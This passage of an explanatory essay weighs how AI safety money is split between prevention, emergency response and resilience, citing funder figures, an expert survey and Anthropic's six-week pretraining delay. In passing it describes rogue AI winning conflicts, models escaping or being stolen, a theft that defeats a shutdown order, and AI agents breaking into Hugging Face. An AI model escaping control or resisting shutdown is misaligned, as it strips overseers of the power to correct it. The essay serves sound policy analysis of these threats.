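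The choice between funding response and funding prevention depends on this share, because prevention can also stop conflicts that people would lose. The earlier choice between shutdown drills and a list of emergency contacts did not depend on it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out how the layers affect one another, and including those effects could change the ranking for AI. Better testing would probably catch weak systems more easily than strong ones. If 30 of 100 failures are winnable, and better testing stops 20 of those and 10 of the others, then only 10 of the remaining 70 are winnable, or about 14%. The response spending in the example would then be worth less than half as much as before.

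Hardened infrastructure has the opposite effect. Gruetzemacher hopes it would make some unwinnable conflicts winnable. If it raised the winnable share from 30% to 50%, it would cut the overall danger by 9% with the old response and by 18% with the improved one. For example, a manual shutdown at a power station is more useful if the government has practised ordering it. Moral hazard could undo part of the gain.

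The best way to split the money also depends on the size of the budget. The first shutdown drill probably teaches officials more than the fiftieth, so after a while the next dollar does more good in another layer. A donor with $1 million might reasonably give it all to one layer, but a government with $1 billion should probably fund all three. The model doesn't cover how much of that $1 billion should go to AI rather than pandemics or nuclear war.

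### What each kind of failure calls for

| What people expect | What they should pay for first | When that money does little |
|---|---|---|
| **A winnable conflict** | Detection, legal and technical means of shutting systems down, hardened infrastructure | The AI has won before anyone notices, or there is no hostile AI to shut down |
| **An unwinnable conflict** | Alignment, security that keeps models from escaping or being stolen, slower development | Obedient AI gradually replaces workers and officials |
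| **Gradual loss of control** | Institutions that can overrule AI, protection of people's income and political power, limits on dependence | A rogue AI attacks within months |

The last row is the hardest to budget for. A government can buy monitoring software or pay researchers to work on alignment, but it can't simply buy an institution that will still answer to citizens when it no longer needs their work. Some parts are fairly concrete, since a ministry could keep enough trained staff to pay pensions without AI, and a law could give citizens shares in AI companies that no minister could take away. Researchers don't yet have a convincing plan for the rest, so much of the early money would have to go towards finding one.

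A few measures would help in all three situations. One is to keep people able to run essential services by hand. Officials fighting a rogue AI could then order a longer shutdown without starving anyone. This ability would also close some of the easy routes by which a stronger AI might seize control, and it would keep a country from gradually becoming unable to switch AI off. It would help least against a superintelligence, which might well find another route.

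Safety money could also go to outside inspection. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law should require every company building the most advanced models to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists this among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace of development. Inspectors could find a misaligned model before its release, or notice sooner that one was misbehaving. They could also report how many decisions a company had handed to AI, but only if someone asked them to check.

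A measure that reduces every kind of danger can still be a worse use of money than one that reduces a single kind. Suppose inspection cut every kind of danger by 3%, and the same money spent on alignment cut the danger of an unwinnable conflict by 30%. Alignment would be better if unwinnable conflicts made up more than a tenth of the total danger. Broad measures are most attractive when they are cheap or when people have no idea which danger is largest.

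### Where the money goes now

The fullest count of private giving is in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors support individual projects. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main AI safety priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical research, security, training people for the field |
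| **OpenAI Foundation** | $0 | $250 million | Defences against biological and cyber threats, safety of AI models, effects on young people |
| **Longview Philanthropy** | $60 million | $200 million | Advice to large donors, a fund for advanced AI |
| **Macroscopic** | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between AIs |
| **Astralis Foundation** | Not listed | $100 million | Capacity in Asia and Europe, international cooperation |
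| **Survival and Flourishing Fund** | $35 million | $64 million | Restrictions on AI, including speed limits and off switches, and controls built into hardware |
| **Seven smaller funders** | $32 million | $138 million | Mostly research, governance and new organisations |

These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times as much. The real increase is probably smaller. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's total includes other causes such as animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants in June but had published no list of them by 1 November.

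*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) puts American investment in developing advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even the donors' total of $1.85 billion is less than 1% of that.

The bulletin doesn't divide the money by layer, but the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, favours prevention. In September, it reported committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Most of this funding suits the concern that people couldn't win a conflict with AI, though research on monitoring would also help if they could. The OpenAI Foundation's programme is the clearest example of large-scale funding for resilience.

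Few funders list gradual loss of control among their topics. An exception is the GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. Its topics include loss of control in general, concentration of power, and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour.

Manifund's descriptions hardly mention emergency planning. The nearest thing may be an interest in off switches from Jaan Tallinn, the founding donor of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for getting AI companies to inspect one another under independent supervision, mainly to find security weaknesses through which a model could escape before its release. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI that accepts correction or shutdown. It gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants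 in its first round and had paid a further $75,000 in prizes by the end of September. Larger funders may support similar research under other names.

Government money is harder to count, partly because spending on power grids, hospitals and cybersecurity also buys some resilience against AI. Programmes aimed directly at AI safety mostly pay for prevention. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has pooled more than £27 million, some of it from companies and private donors. Two US government research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years.

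Favouring prevention is defensible because it is the only layer that helps in conflicts people would lose, but spending almost nothing on response would be harder to defend. Another $50 million would add less than 3% to the donors' total, and it would have to be remarkably productive to cut the chance of alignment failing by 10%. The same sum would be among the first large amounts anyone had given for response if it went to exercises, emergency contacts and the means to shut down data centres. Nobody has shown that $50 million would halve the failure rate of a response, as assumed in the worked example, but a few exercises would be a cheap way to identify the main obstacles.

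### Which measures experts think could work

Money spent campaigning for a law does little good if the law never passes. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts on AI technology and policy to judge 11 kinds of measure that might push developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views.

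The experts weren't very hopeful about any of the measures, and over the three rounds they became more sceptical that most of them were feasible. They thought the two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. They considered comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

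This suggests that funders should start with work that doesn't need Congress. Romanosky and colleagues mention well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers who look for dangerous flaws in a company's models. Both are cheap and would help people notice failures sooner.

The ranking reflects how desirable and feasible the measures seemed, not how much they would reduce the danger. If a government ever required audits, they might do far more good than a voluntary standard. A donor could therefore reasonably back a law with a one-in-ten chance of passing if it would be more than ten times as useful as the voluntary alternative. The experts also did not compare prevention with response or resilience, since all 11 categories were about influencing developers.

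The experts' answers are also old for this subject. The panel met in January and February 2025, well over a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Since then, the head of a leading AI company has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The experts might now rate such measures as more feasible, though a chief executive's support doesn't mean a majority in Congress would vote for them.

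### The case for putting resilience first

Several recent writers would make resilience the main priority. In July, Jackson argued for it using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, however good the safety devices are. AI agents are going into systems that already fit this description, and they act faster than people can follow. In a survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

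If accidents will be common, a country's success with AI depends on its benefits from AI minus its accident costs. Jackson shows that a country that gets advanced AI second, but has accident costs 5% lower than the leader's, can overtake the leader. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year.

- **If accidents cost the leader 90 a year**, it keeps 10. The follower pays 85.5 and keeps 14.5. A five-year head start is worth 50 to the leader, and the follower makes that up in a little over 11 years.
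- **If accidents cost the leader 102 a year**, it loses 2 every year it uses AI, while the follower pays 96.9 and gains 3.1.
- **If accidents cost only 10 a year**, the leader keeps 90 and the follower 90.5. The same head start is now worth 450, and catching up takes 900 years.

The argument is strong if AI accidents come to do nearly as much harm as AI does good, and weak if they stay rare. Jackson thinks the incidents so far have done relatively little damage, which is closer to the third case.

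The argument also gives companies and governments a selfish reason to pay for defences they might otherwise leave to others. A port that can keep unloading ships during an AI failure protects its own income. Jackson wants action from firms, cities and infrastructure operators as well as national governments. Jackson also finds that the American and Chinese AI strategies mention risk but don't treat managing it as a source of national advantage.

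However, Jackson deliberately leaves out global catastrophes. The scenarios involve frequent damage that society survives, so they are a good reason to buy generators and backup systems but only indirect evidence about a war with a rogue AI. The generators would also help in such a war if people could win it, but they would do little against a superintelligence that could defeat every human defence.

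A second RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), applies a similar idea to rivalry between states. Drawing on the Cold War, it proposes that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and prepare for an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that no country feels it must win the race or strike first. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it, which makes it easier to adopt but leaves the risk from the AI itself mostly for others to address.

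Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and call resilience the most neglected defence today. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part. They take AI's potential seriously, but they rank defences this way because they expect its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. If they are right, there will usually be time to repair, adapt and prepare. Someone who expects an AI to go from useful assistant to superintelligence within a year would have good reason to put alignment first.

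In the layered model, neglect is a reason to spend because the first improvements tend to be the cheapest. The OpenAI Foundation's planned $250 million has weakened that reason a little since 2025, although much of the money may go to defences against people who misuse AI. Gruetzemacher adds the political argument that hardening infrastructure can begin now, before anyone solves alignment or agrees to a slowdown. The Knight First Amendment Institute likewise favours forms of resilience that don't require extraordinary government powers, though it also has to explain why governments have been so reluctant to pay for them.

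These are good reasons to fund resilience now, whatever people's chances in a war with AI. They don't show that resilience should come before alignment, because most of them are about how easy the work is and how well it handles moderate accidents. In the worst conflicts, resilience matters mainly if it can let people win a war they would otherwise lose, and that is still untested.

### What a six-week delay buys

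Slower development is a form of prevention in which a company loses mostly time and business. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

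Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

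The AI Futures Project estimated how much extra time the six-week delay would give everyone else before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The gain is much shorter than the delay largely because Anthropic's staff can keep finding better methods in the meantime and use them when training starts in January.

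In the same model, a "waiting period" has much larger effects. During this period, a company may not use a significantly more capable new AI model to help build later ones. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90. The estimates assume that companies follow the rule for as long as AI is speeding up AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
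|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait does more than a single pause because it applies to each new AI model, and it slows the process by which better AI produces still better AI. All of these figures are medians from very wide ranges. Nobody has seen AI fully automate AI research, so Lifland can't check the model against a real case.

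Two or three days would hardly change any of the three chances in the layered model. But the estimate measures only time, and Anthropic may gain more from how it uses the six weeks. Better security could stop a theft like the one that defeats the President's shutdown order in the story of Agent-4 and its rivals. The transferred staff are also expensive. If each cost Anthropic $1 million a year in pay and computing, an invented but plausible figure, 100 of them would cost as much in a year as the Astralis Foundation hopes to raise in 2026.

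Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point about earlier temporary slowdowns, in remarks that Fortune (2026) published in September. Adler wanted companies to spend the extra time on "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing, and to slow down in ways that outsiders could predict and verify. Anthropic's delay partly meets the first of these requests. But like OpenAI's pauses, it is one company's decision about one model, and it does nothing to secure the models of less careful rivals.

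Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time people need. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks people would need many years to become confident that they know how to align a superintelligence. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with the Chinese government. Axios reported that the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 would also spread power across more companies and countries.

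This disagreement affects where a donor's money should go. If one or two more years of alignment work would be enough, it should go to researchers and security, and delays of a few months are valuable. If the work will take ten years, the scarcest thing is an agreement between governments, so the money should go to diplomacy and to ways of checking that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model.

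Slowing development of the most advanced models would do less to prevent gradual loss of control. Companies and ministries could keep handing more work to existing models throughout a ten-year delay unless someone also paid to keep people in charge of that work.
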